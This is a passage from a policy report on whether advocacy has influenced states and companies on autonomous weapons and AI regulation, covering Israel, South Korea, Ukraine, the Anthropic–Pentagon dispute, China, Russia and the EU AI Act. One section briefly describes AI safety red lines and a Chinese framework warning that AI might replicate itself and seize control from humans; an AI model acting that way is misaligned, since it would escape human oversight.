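Israel cites threats from Iran and from armed groups on its borders. In the CCW it has argued that existing law is sufficient and that autonomous weapons might comply with the law of war better than soldiers do. It also has exports to protect, since a treaty with a broad definition of autonomous weapons could cover the Harpy, a loitering munition that it has exported for decades. Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy, which searches for radar signals and dives onto their source without an operator choosing the target, and has sold it to China, India, South Korea and Türkiye.

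Israel's human rights groups are experienced and have international allies, but they work mainly on the occupation and on conduct in Gaza. Autonomous weapons have never become a large domestic cause. Journalists have had more effect on the debate. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the army had used a program called Lavender to mark thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike. The army said the program was only a database that helped analysts cross-check intelligence. On either account, a treaty limited to autonomous weapons might not cover such a program.

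No change in Israeli weapons policy can be traced to the campaign, and Israel's position in UN votes has hardened. The closest thing to a concession came from Microsoft, a supplier, which cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit in September 2025. This followed press reports that the unit used the services to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, and months of protest by Microsoft staff. Israel reportedly moved the data elsewhere, so although the protesters influenced Microsoft, they probably did not change what the unit did.

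### South Korea and the KAIST boycott

South Korea has faced North Korea across a fortified border since 1953 and is running short of conscripts. Its armed forces shrank by about a fifth in the six years to 2025, to roughly 450,000. Machines that can watch a fence or coastline are therefore more useful to it than to an army with plenty of recruits. Samsung's arms division had developed a sentry gun for the border by 2006. Journalists reported that it could fire on its own, while officials insisted that a soldier made the decision to fire.

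Korean peace groups can campaign freely, and some are well established, such as People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, but they have usually given more attention to conscription, arms exports and relations with the North. The government has been less hostile to new rules than the United States or Israel. It told the CCW in 2015 that the talks should not hamper civilian robotics, and in 2023 it joined the United States, Britain and others in proposing draft articles based on existing law. In September 2024 it hosted a summit in Seoul where 61 countries endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" on military AI. It also votes for the UN General Assembly's resolutions. South Korea's civilian AI law exempts defence.

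Campaigners had their clearest success in the five countries at KAIST, a leading South Korean science university. In February 2018 KAIST opened a research centre on defence AI with Hanwha Systems, part of a group that made cluster munitions. On 4 April more than 50 AI and robotics researchers from about 30 countries announced in a letter that they would not visit KAIST or work with anyone there. Toby Walsh, the Australian computer scientist who organised the letter, timed it for the week before states met in Geneva. The signatories said their boycott would last until the university's president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

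The president, Sung-Chul Shin, gave that assurance almost at once, using the campaign's own phrase, and Walsh called off the boycott within days. Measured by preference attainment, the campaign was a nearly complete success. It is harder to say how much KAIST's conduct changed. Shin maintained that the university had never intended to build such weapons, and the centre stayed open, with projects that included navigation for large unmanned submarines and software for recognising and tracking objects. Either could contribute to an autonomous weapon, and nobody outside the university could check whether it kept its promise.

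Even so, the boycott shows how pressure can work in a state under threat. KAIST depends on foreign co-authors, foreign visitors and its international reputation, and the signatories could threaten all three. They had no such leverage over the South Korean army, which could give the same work to a government laboratory or a private firm.

### India

India plans for war with both Pakistan and China. In May 2025 it fought Pakistan for four days, and both sides used drones on a larger scale than in their earlier fighting. India's drones included Israeli-made loitering munitions. The Indian army had begun receiving an Indian-made loitering munition in 2024.

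India has taken a leading part in the talks. An Indian diplomat, Amandeep Singh Gill, chaired the CCW's group of governmental experts in its first two years, 2017 and 2018, when states agreed on a first set of non-binding principles. But India considers a treaty premature. Its distinctive argument, made to the General Assembly in 2013, is that new controls must not widen the technology gap between states. Indian officials remember decades of being refused nuclear and missile technology, and they suspect that a ban would let the countries that already have advanced weapons keep their lead.

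That argument also separates India from many countries it usually sides with. Human Rights Watch recorded that the Non-Aligned Movement, to which India belongs, has called several times since 2018 for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. India has not blocked the movement's statements, but it has not changed its own position.

Domestic campaigners are in a weak position to object. Indian law restricts foreign funding for non-governmental organisations, and Amnesty International closed its Indian operation in 2020 after the government froze its bank accounts. Most discussion of military AI comes from retired officers and think tanks, who tend to worry that India is falling behind. No Indian concession is clearly traceable to advocacy.

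### Ukraine

Ukraine is the hardest case for the view that democracies will accept limits on autonomous weapons. It is defending itself against a larger invading army and relies on drones to make up for its smaller numbers. CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Ukraine fields some 400 types of drones and uses hundreds of thousands of them every month.

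A drone usually needs a radio link to its pilot, which the enemy can jam, and it may take three to six people to hit one target with one small drone. Software that recognises targets and steers the drone through the last part of its flight reduces both problems, and CSIS describes such functions as routine in Ukraine. It says that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can do everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, and that Russia has come closest. In January 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital affairs and its defence minister three years later, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous drones were "a logical and inevitable next step".

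Civil society in Ukraine is strong, but much of it sides with the army on this question. Volunteers raise money for drones and help build them. In 2016 volunteers drew the digital map that became Delta, the software Ukraine now uses to coordinate its drones. Campaigners asking for restraint would have to persuade people whose relatives are at the front.

Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky nevertheless told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the world urgently needed global rules on AI in weapons, and compared the task to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. He did not say whether the rules should be binding, or whether Ukraine would accept limits while Russia was still attacking.

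Events in 2026 did not settle either point. Ukraine was not among the seven governments that proposed treaty negotiations at the Review Conference in November, or among the three that Reuters named as opponents of binding rules. Its absence from both lists leaves its position on binding rules unclear.

Ukraine can now trade its battlefield data for allied support. Under an August agreement, Britain became the first foreign partner with access to the data. Großwald's *Britain Gains Access to Ukraine's Battlefield-AI Corpus* reports that the collection holds about five million labelled images and that, by the defence ministry's unaudited account, models trained on them already detect targets automatically.

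Ukraine's request for global rules is consistent with this policy. Ukraine would gain a great deal if Russia had to restrain itself, but nothing from restraining itself alone. Russia opposes binding rules, so Ukraine can ask for them without much risk of having to follow them soon. Ukraine also recently suspended its participation in a landmine treaty, which suggests that it would not let a legal commitment deprive it of a weapon it needed.

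### Google and Anthropic

Some campaigners have tried to influence armies through the companies that supply them. In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. The following spring about 4,000 employees signed a letter saying that the company should not be "in the business of war", and around a dozen resigned. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control organised a letter supporting the employees, signed by more than a thousand academics.

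Google gave way in June 2018, saying it would not renew the contract and publishing principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. The staff had the same advantage as KAIST's critics, because Google needed skilled engineers who could easily find work elsewhere. Their letter came from inside the company, so outside groups can claim only part of the credit.

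The Pentagon found other contractors. In March 2026 it made the Maven Smart System a permanent programme, and CSIS describes the system as effectively the backbone of the military's effort to connect its forces. On 4 February 2025 Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained the change by saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. By the end of that year the Pentagon was offering Google's Gemini model to its own staff. The voluntary pledge had lasted more than six years, while Google had little to lose by keeping it, and no law prevented the company from dropping it.

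Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began on 9 January 2026, when Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to let the military put their AI models to "any lawful use". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions, including designating the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with the military and military contractors.

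The refusal was narrow. The armed forces were already using Claude, which, according to NOTUS, helped organise about a thousand attacks in the first 24 hours of the American war with Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but did not rule out such weapons permanently. The coalition wants a permanent ban on systems that target people, even if those systems are reliable.

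The courts split because the government had relied on two different laws. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) explains that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic requested a rehearing, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026), but the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

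The dispute is poor evidence about transnational advocacy, because the company was defending its own contract terms and had a product the Pentagon wanted. No campaign group has comparable leverage. The dispute does show that a supplier in a democracy can publicly refuse its own military and win at least one case against it. But the refusal hurt the company badly, and the government's position hardened. The June memorandum required agencies to prevent companies from blocking the use of AI systems on which troops depend, and to end contracts with firms that repeatedly acted against the new policy. Hegseth's order came before the dispute, so the dispute did not create this policy, but it may have helped bring it before the president.

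The episode brought campaigners attention. WILPF used it to argue for a treaty. Liang links the Senate's new interest to unease about the administration's changes to military AI policy. If Congress passes the committee's rules, historians will have to separate the dispute's effect from those of the memorandum, the war with Iran and many years of lobbying.

### Threat and industrial interest compared

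All five governments face armed rivals and have weapons makers, so either fact could explain why none has led the push for a treaty. Differences among the five governments offer a better test. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute that tracks the arms trade, provides a rough measure of industrial interest.

| State | Main adversary | Place in the arms trade, 2020–24 | Position on binding rules by 2026 |
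|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | Largest exporter | Opposed |
| Israel | Iran and allied armed groups | Eighth-largest exporter | Opposed |
| South Korea | North Korea | Tenth-largest exporter | Prefers voluntary measures |
| India | Pakistan and China | Second-largest importer | Calls a treaty premature |
| Ukraine | Russia | Largest importer | Wants global rules, legal form unclear |

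The threat a country faces is a poor guide to its position on rules for autonomous weapons. No army is likely to invade the United States, yet its public position is closer to firm opposition than that of Ukraine, which is at war. Industrial interest is a somewhat better guide, because the largest arms exporter opposes rules and the largest importer has asked for them. But South Korea sells far more weapons than India and has been friendlier to the UN process. Total arms exports are also a crude measure of what a country expects to earn from autonomous weapons. Ukraine's drone makers hope to sell abroad after the war, and its government may become more protective of them.

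India and Pakistan provide a sharper comparison because they are each other's rivals. Pakistan called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2013, before almost any other government, and India has resisted one throughout. Their different technological prospects can explain these opposite policies, which their shared rivalry alone cannot. India has the larger economy and software industry and could expect to win a race in autonomous weapons, while Pakistan would benefit from stopping one. A government's position seems to depend on whether it expects to be ahead of its rival, which is related to industrial interest but does not depend on exports.

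Neither explanation accounts for the American switch to a no vote in 2025, which followed a change of administration. China did not suddenly become more dangerous that year, and the arms industry was already interested in autonomy. American campaigners therefore have some reason to care who wins elections, although the Biden administration had deleted "control" from the directive.

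## Case histories from China, Russia and other non-democracies

American campaigners can read the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, question officials about it and ask Congress to change it. Little of this is possible in China or Russia. Yet China has supported a partial ban on autonomous weapons since 2018, and Pakistan, Egypt and Cuba called for a full ban before Austria did. A government can therefore support a ban without allowing campaigners to work at home, but it is then much harder to find out whether anyone persuaded it.

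### How people lobby where campaigning is restricted

In *Lobbying the Autocrat*, Grömping and Teets (2023) describe three disadvantages that advocates face in non-democracies: they have fewer ways into the policy process, officials want less of their information, and the state controls them more tightly. But autocratic governments still need expertise and want to look legitimate, and their ministries do not always agree, which gives advocates openings. In Russia, child welfare groups used their expertise and the political opening created by scandals to get key language into a reform. Ethiopian environmental groups influenced forestry policy by running pilot projects and finding allies among decision makers.

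In both cases the groups knew things that officials did not. But on weapons, the army holds the information and has little use for an outsider's field reports. Experts in these countries are therefore likely to have more influence over civilian AI than over military AI.

Restrictions on foreign funding also constrain advocacy, and not only in autocracies. Hall and colleagues count 130 countries that have them. Freedom House rates only about 60 countries Not Free, so more than half of the 130 must be democracies or something in between. China and Russia also control the organisations directly. Since 2017 China has required foreign groups to register with the police and find an official sponsor. Russia closed the Moscow offices of Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International in April 2022, and in 2025 it declared Amnesty "undesirable", which makes it an offence to take part in the group's work.

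Several narrower channels remain in China. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association is formally non-governmental but works closely with the foreign ministry. Think tanks such as the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, tied to the state security ministry, meet foreign experts with official permission. Scientists advise the government through expert committees and attend private dialogues abroad. These bodies carry messages in both directions. In June 2026 a Fudan University centre published *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges*, in which the ambassador calls military AI an "irreversible trend". A foreign scholar who visits such a centre may be lobbying China or being lobbied by it.

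Other groups work outside permitted channels. *Autocrats’ Digital Advances Underscore the Need for Civil Society* (Kerley, 2025) describes activists who evade censorship in China and researchers who analysed leaked documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells censorship systems abroad. This work can help citizens and embarrass suppliers, but it does not give advocates access to government ministries. Kerley works for the National Endowment for Democracy, which the US Congress funds and whose grants are the kind of foreign money these governments want to keep out.

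### China's partial ban

In December 2016 China suggested a protocol on the use of autonomous weapons, modelled on the one that bans blinding lasers. In April 2018 its delegation in Geneva called for a short protocol that would ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons but leave states free to develop them. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, said in *Call growing for treaty to ban killer robots*, a Voice of America report on that year's talks carried by PTV News, that China's position and Russia's support for a non-binding agreement were putting pressure on the United States. Any such pressure did not work, as the United States was still refusing binding rules eight years later.

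China's ban was also narrower than it sounded. A paper that China circulated at the April 2018 talks listed five features of the weapons it had in mind:

- They carry enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes at any point while they carry out a task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and expand their own abilities beyond what people expect.

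In 2022 China used the same features to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it said states should ban. It said "acceptable" ones could be highly autonomous as long as they complied with the law of war and people could suspend them.

No competent general would buy a weapon with all five features. A weapon that kills regardless of its target already breaks the rule against indiscriminate attacks. An army could also take almost any system outside the ban by adding a way to call off an attack. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) notes that armed forces have already used AI-enabled drones with significant autonomous functions in recent wars. Such a drone would probably be "acceptable" to China if its operator could recall it, even if software had picked the target. The campaigners want to ban weapons that target people, even if someone can switch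 them off.

China's scheme resembles the two-tiered approach they favour, but this is weak evidence of influence. Several European governments were proposing much the same thing around the same time, and China had listed the scheme's five features four years earlier.

China's statements since then have served its rivalry with the United States at least as well as they have served disarmament. The Chinese ambassador Li Song presented a position paper on military AI in December 2021 and said that China opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority", the South China Morning Post reported. In March 2026, the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. He was answering a question about the Pentagon's demand that American companies let it use their AI without restriction, according to China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld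 in military AI applications* (2026).

The spokesman of the Chinese armed forces has used the campaign's vocabulary, or something close to it. The spiral model would require independent groups in China to quote Jiang's words against the army's own drones, but none could do so safely.

By October 2025 China had become somewhat more favourable to a treaty. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said it supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", and that states should first agree on a working description of the weapons and the scope of the rules. The Geneva experts settled a definition in September 2026, which met part of that condition. Two months later, China and Iran were among the states that said they supported or would accept a new protocol, according to *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Guardian reporting.

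China had named a condition, other states partly met it, and China did not publicly add another, which is some evidence that it was willing to accept a protocol. But that willingness was never tested, because Russia objected first and China could expect it to. China had also defended the consensus rule that made Russia's objection decisive. In a working paper of November 2025, China (2025) told the other parties to uphold consensus and to balance "legitimate military security needs" against humanitarian concerns. If China had wanted a protocol badly, it could have joined the seven governments that proposed treaty talks, or voted for the Austrian resolutions instead of abstaining. SIPRI notes that China also abstained in 2024 on a milder resolution about responsible military AI.

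### Expert dialogues and Chinese official texts

Private dialogues are the most plausible way for foreign experts to influence Chinese policy. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have run one on AI and national security since 2019. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, led the Chinese side, so the participants had access to officials. But the dialogue cannot have produced the five features China uses to define lethal autonomous weapons, because China published them in 2018.

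The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, deal with the most capable AI models. Participants have included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner. The participants publish a statement after each meeting, so researchers can compare its date and wording with Chinese official texts.

The dates alone rule out two of the apparent matches. The first statement came out on 31 October 2023, about two weeks after Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative. The fourth came out in Shanghai on 25 July 2025, one day before the government released an action plan on AI governance, which officials must have drafted well before the statement appeared.

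The second meeting, held in Beijing in March 2024, is a better candidate for having influenced policy. Its statement proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. In September 2024 a national standards committee issued the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that AI might in future acquire outside resources, replicate itself and try to take control from humans. The statement could have influenced the framework in the six months between them, and their wording is similar.

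Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who signed the March statement, could also have carried the idea to officials, since he has chaired the government's expert committee on AI governance since 2019. But that year, four years before the dialogues began, the committee had already adopted a principle that AI should be safe and controllable. China had also signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement that mentions loss of control, in November 2023, and Chinese scientists read the same research as scientists elsewhere. The dialogues may have moved the idea into the framework sooner, or given officials confidence that foreign scientists took it seriously, but the published texts are not enough to distinguish either effect from coincidence.

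Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that advises on AI safety and explains Chinese policy to foreigners, has a more direct link to one text. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework for advanced models with the state-supported Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The cover names Concordia, so its contribution can be established without process tracing. But the framework is voluntary and binds neither the government nor the laboratory.

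Domestic experts have had a clearer influence on civilian regulation. In April 2023 China's internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI that would have required companies to guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data. Chinese academics and companies objected. The final version in July required only effective measures to improve the data, and it exempted systems not offered to the public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who has interviewed people involved in Chinese AI regulation, says scholars and think tanks regularly contribute to such rules. This fits the expectation that expertise counts for more in civilian policy, though in this case the expertise came from Chinese people and weakened the rules.

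### What secrecy does to the evidence

Researchers can weigh a Pentagon official's explanation of why the 2023 directive dropped the word "control", but they have no similar explanation for China's five features or Russia's instructions to its diplomats. China's internet regulator publishes draft rules for comment but not the comments it receives, and the Chinese army does not publish draft doctrine.

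People with inside knowledge have reasons to mislead. A Chinese adviser who had used a foreign argument to persuade a general would be unwise to boast about it, while the organisers of private dialogues depend on donors who like to hear that the meetings influence policy. The public record may therefore understate the advisers' achievements and overstate the organisers'.

An invented example shows how little silence proves. Suppose that a researcher thinks there is a 30 percent chance that experts influenced a policy, and that influence would leave a public trace 60 percent of the time in Britain but 10 percent of the time in China. For simplicity, suppose also that a trace never appears without influence. If the researcher finds no trace in Britain, the chance falls to

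(0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 0.15

In China it falls only to

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 0.28

A researcher who finds nothing in the record should therefore halve their confidence that advocacy had influence in the British case, but barely lower it in the Chinese one. Finding nothing does not support claims of hidden influence in either case, because it never raises the estimate above the initial 30 percent.

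Conduct is slightly easier to study than motives. The Chinese armed forces publish some of their purchasing notices, and in 2021 researchers at Georgetown University used them to examine 343 contracts for AI equipment. Such records can show that an army is buying target-recognition software, but not whether an officer has to approve each attack.

### Russia's legal argument

Russia has been more consistent than China, and more hostile. In a series of papers to the CCW, it has argued that the law of war applies to every weapon, including autonomous ones, that states already have to check whether a new weapon is lawful before they use it, and that the people who plan and order an attack remain responsible for it. Russia concludes that existing law leaves no gap for a treaty to fill, and that each state should decide for itself how its forces keep weapons under control. It adds that autonomous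 systems may make fewer mistakes than soldiers.

The United States, Israel and Britain have made similar points, so the argument is not unique to autocracies. It is weakest on the review of new weapons, which an army conducts itself, usually in secret. Outsiders cannot tell whether the army examined how the weapon behaves after losing contact with its operator. Russia also made outside checks harder in 2019, when it withdrew its recognition of the international commission that can investigate serious violations of the laws of war.

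The United States has often sided with Russia in talks on autonomous weapons. Amnesty International UK blamed both countries when the 2021 review conference failed. In September 2026 their negotiators removed several safeguards from the draft text, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation. But diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused Russia of filibustering in November and said the Americans had been looking for a text that everyone could accept.

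On the last night of that conference, one delegation was able to get wording removed from the draft. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the changes hour by hour. Supporters of a treaty had already given up the word "protocol". At about two in the morning, they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases were gone.

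Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The claim may have been a bargaining tactic. If it was true, nothing that campaigners or other diplomats said in Geneva that week could have changed the result, because the decision was up to officials in Moscow, whom campaigners have no way to reach.

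Russians could still read about the outcome. The daily newspaper Kommersant relayed Reuters' account in *Переговоры ООН по автономному оружию завершились без обязывающих ограничений* (2026), which reported that the talks had ended without binding limits and named Russia among the opponents. The state outlet Sputnik was more selective in its Chinese-language report, *各國同意兩年內制定監管致命自主武器協議* (2026). It reported that states had agreed to draw up rules within two years and quoted the disappointment of Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch, but did not mention Russia's objections. Shaming depends on an audience that can hurt the government, and Russian readers had no safe way to act on what they read.

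### Limits on observers in Geneva

Campaigners attend CCW meetings as observers. So do international organisations and states that have not joined the convention (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). Observers cannot block a decision, but they can speak, circulate legal drafts and brief small delegations without their own specialist. SIPRI reports that some states, which it does not name, have tried over the years to keep civil society out of certain sessions of the experts' group.

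Russia's objection in 2024 pushed one annual meeting into informal session. Russia went further in November 2026. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reports that it would agree to the agendas of two smaller CCW meetings to review the rules on mines and explosive remnants only if observers spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". If any party complained that an observer had broken this rule, the whole slot would end. The other parties refused, and both meetings closed without adopting an agenda.

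Russia's main target was the European Union, not campaigners. The EU has attended as an observer since 1995 and often uses its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. But the conditions would have applied to every observer, including the Red Cross. A campaigner who described a Russian drone strike on civilians could have silenced everyone else waiting to speak.

Ireland, speaking as president of the EU's Council, said the conditions would amount to "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany objected that they would take powers from the conference president. Britain, Panama and the United States also opposed them, although the United States agreed with Russia about the treaty. The two governments that most disappointed campaigners on substance in the earlier case histories were therefore willing to defend the campaigners' right to be heard.

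The dispute carried over to the review conference, where Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The conference lasted only five days, so each hour spent on procedure helped the side that wanted no result. The states eventually discussed the substance, but they did the final drafting in private, and observers could do little except wait for news.

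Limits of this kind probably make no difference to Russia's position, which campaigners were not going to change. They have more effect on small delegations between the opposing camps, which rely on outside lawyers to explain changes of wording during late-night negotiations. Sympathetic officials can partly make up for the limits. In January 2026, the Dutch chair of the experts' group held a separate online meeting with observers to take them through his latest draft.

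### Why Pakistan, Egypt and Cuba supported a ban early

Pakistan was the first country to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. Egypt, Cuba, Ecuador and the Holy See followed within a year. Pakistan, Egypt and Cuba all restrict independent groups, though Pakistan holds competitive elections, and none of the three had a strong domestic campaign on autonomous weapons.

| State | Called for a ban | CCW | Landmine treaty | Cluster munitions treaty |
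|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | May 2013 | Party | Outside | Outside |
| Egypt | May 2014 | Signed, never ratified | Outside | Outside |
| Cuba | May 2014 | Party | Outside | Joined in 2016 |

Weakness is the most obvious explanation, but it does not fully explain which countries called for a ban, because Georgia and Vietnam also have much stronger neighbours and neither called for one in those years. Egypt and Cuba, like Pakistan, each have an old rival with better technology, Israel for Egypt and the United States for Cuba. Pakistan had another reason to dislike remote killing, because American drones had carried out hundreds of strikes on its territory since 2004.

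Pakistan's later behaviour is also hard to reconcile with this account. It has since acquired armed drones from China and Türkiye, and it used drones against India in May 2025. Although it had more to give up than in 2013, at the 2026 conference it was still pressing for a decision that, it said, "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". A supporter of the weakness theory could reply that Pakistan would still gain from a ban because India remains ahead.

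Diplomatic alignment explains less. All three countries belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, but they took their positions years before the movement began calling for a binding instrument, so they may have led it rather than followed. Cuba is close to Russia but disagrees with it on this subject. Alignment may help explain why the three kept their policy once most of their usual partners shared it.

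Persuasion deserves more credit than the lack of domestic campaigns suggests, because campaigners could reach Pakistani and Cuban diplomats without entering either country. Pakistan called for a ban on 30 May 2013, about five weeks after the coalition's public launch, during the UN Human Rights Council's debate on Christof Heyns's report about lethal robots. That day's debate would not have happened without the report. Yet dozens of governments heard the same arguments, and only Pakistan responded by asking for a ban. The network seems to have given Pakistan the opportunity to make the request, but Pakistan's own situation seems to explain why it did.

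The treaties in the table support the same conclusion. Campaigners had far stronger evidence of harm from landmines and cluster munitions than from autonomous weapons, which did not yet exist, and Pakistan and Egypt still refused to join either treaty. The humanitarian case alone is therefore unlikely to have convinced them to oppose autonomous weapons. A humanitarian motive is more plausible for Cuba, which later gave up cluster munitions.

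Egypt's support for a ban has committed it to especially little, because it is not a party to the CCW. But it did care about taking part. On the last day of the 2026 conference, after the organisers had kept several non-members out of the negotiations, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair.

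## Rights groups and general AI laws

Parliaments leave a much fuller record than arms negotiators. When a legislature considers regulating face recognition, welfare algorithms or hiring software, rights groups submit written demands, and officials publish drafts, amendments and votes. Researchers can often see when a demand was added to a bill or dropped. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the best-documented case. South Korea and Taiwan, two democracies under serious military threat, have since passed general AI laws.

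### How researchers measure influence on a law

The most common way to measure influence is preference attainment, which compares a group's demands with the final text and proved hard to apply to the Pentagon's directive. It works best for specific demands, such as a ban on a named practice. It gives high scores to groups that ask for little, and it can miss defensive victories, because the final text doesn't show which clauses campaigners kept out of a bill.

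*AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023) examined what companies, campaign groups and others told the European Commission in public consultations. Every type of respondent had concerns about AI and supported some regulation, though businesses worried less and wanted laxer rules. The gap between businesses and other respondents was wider in countries with strong AI industries. Since nearly everyone wanted some kind of law, nearly everyone could call the AI Act a success, so we can tell who got their way only from the law's details.

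Meeting counts measure access to officials. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, found that senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, including 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. Such counts leave out phone calls and receptions, and they give a courtesy visit the same weight as a drafting session. Officials may also meet mostly with people who already agree with them.

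Counts of money and staff have a similar problem. Ruohonen (2019), in *David and Goliath*, used the EU's lobbying register to compare business and civil society lobbies on privacy. The average business lobby had only slightly more resources than the average civil society group, but business had far more in total because it had many more lobbies. Either figure could be the right one to use, depending on whether officials respond to the quality of a typical lobbyist or to the number of lobbyists.

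Interviews with the people who drafted a law can show why a clause changed, which texts and meeting counts cannot. But drafters forget, and politicians would usually rather say they were persuaded by citizens than by a company. Campaigners also have a reason to claim influence, because they need to show donors results. Interviews are most useful when a researcher can check them against dated drafts.

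### The campaign against live face recognition

In February 2021 the coalition Reclaim Your Face, led by the network European Digital Rights (EDRi), launched a European Citizens' Initiative, an official petition to which the European Commission must respond if a million people sign it. According to Reclaim Your Face's *New petition calls Europeans to unite for their future*, the signatures also had to come from at least seven countries. In the text that the Commission registered, the coalition asked for a law to "permanently end indiscriminate and arbitrarily-targeted uses of biometric data" that could lead to mass surveillance. That covered much more than live face recognition by the police, and could include use by companies, searches of old footage, and data on people's gait or voice.

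The petition failed. Reclaim Your Face's *How do we make a change?* gives the final total as 78,092 signatures, less than 8 percent of what it needed. The campaign says that almost 30,000 came from Germany, and that it used the petition to get attention, "achieving to put the topic on the political agenda". Earlier lobbying by the same groups might have put the topic on the Commission's agenda, but the petition can't have, because the Commission had already considered a temporary ban on face recognition in public places in a leaked draft policy paper from January 2020.

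Biometric Update reported that in April 2021, shortly before the Commission published its bill, campaigners wrote to ask that the bill prohibit remote biometric identification that enables mass surveillance. Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. The bill banned the police from using it live in public places, with exceptions for finding victims, preventing attacks and catching suspects. Reclaim Your Face welcomed the "in-principle ban" but said it had "enormous holes".

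The campaign did better in the European Parliament. In October 2021 its members helped defeat an attempt, mainly by the centre-right European People's Party, to weaken a non-binding report on police use of AI. In 2022 campaigners met Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two MEPs steering the bill, while 53 organisations were calling for a full ban. He then announced that he would propose a wider ban and called the technology "clearly highly intrusive". Reclaim Your Face presents this as a result of its pressure, but also says he had listened to colleagues in most of the political groups. The EU's data protection authorities had also called for a general ban in June 2021.

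Parliament adopted its version in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It banned anyone from using live identification in public places, without exceptions. Members had rejected amendments that would have restored some exceptions.

Six months earlier, national governments in the EU's Council had instead wanted to keep the exceptions and widen them to cover threats to critical infrastructure. Germany's coalition parties had promised in November 2021 to rule out biometric recognition in public places through European law, but Germany did not get that ban into the Council's text. Parliament gave way on the exceptions during three days of talks in December 2023.

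| Stage | Live face recognition in public places |
|---|---|
| Campaign petition, February 2021 | A permanent ban, as part of a wider ban on biometric mass surveillance |
| Commission bill, April 2021 | Banned for police, except to find victims, prevent imminent threats, or find suspects in 32 kinds of crime |
| Council position, December 2022 | Similar, with a wider exception for threats |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Banned for everyone, without exceptions |
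| Final law, 2024 | Banned for police, with the same three kinds of exception, but only 16 kinds of crime and more safeguards |

The final text of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lets police search for a suspect only if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency the police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. A country must also pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions, so a national parliament can still choose a complete ban.

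How well the campaign did depends on the baseline. Suppose, using invented scores, that no limits scores 0, a complete ban 10, the Commission's bill 5, Parliament's version 9 and the final law 6. The campaign then gained six points over no limits and one over the bill, but lost three compared with Parliament's version. The one-point gain looks like the most that lobbying after April 2021 can have achieved, but it may be an underestimate, because governments might have got the wider exceptions they wanted if Parliament hadn't taken a strong position.

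The campaign probably influenced Parliament's position and may have helped to narrow the exceptions. It had much less success with the governments, whose interior ministries and police forces wanted to use the technology. Austria and Belgium were among the governments that approved the Council's text, though both were friendly to a treaty on autonomous weapons. Security officials can resist limits on their own tools even in countries with no hostile army at the border.

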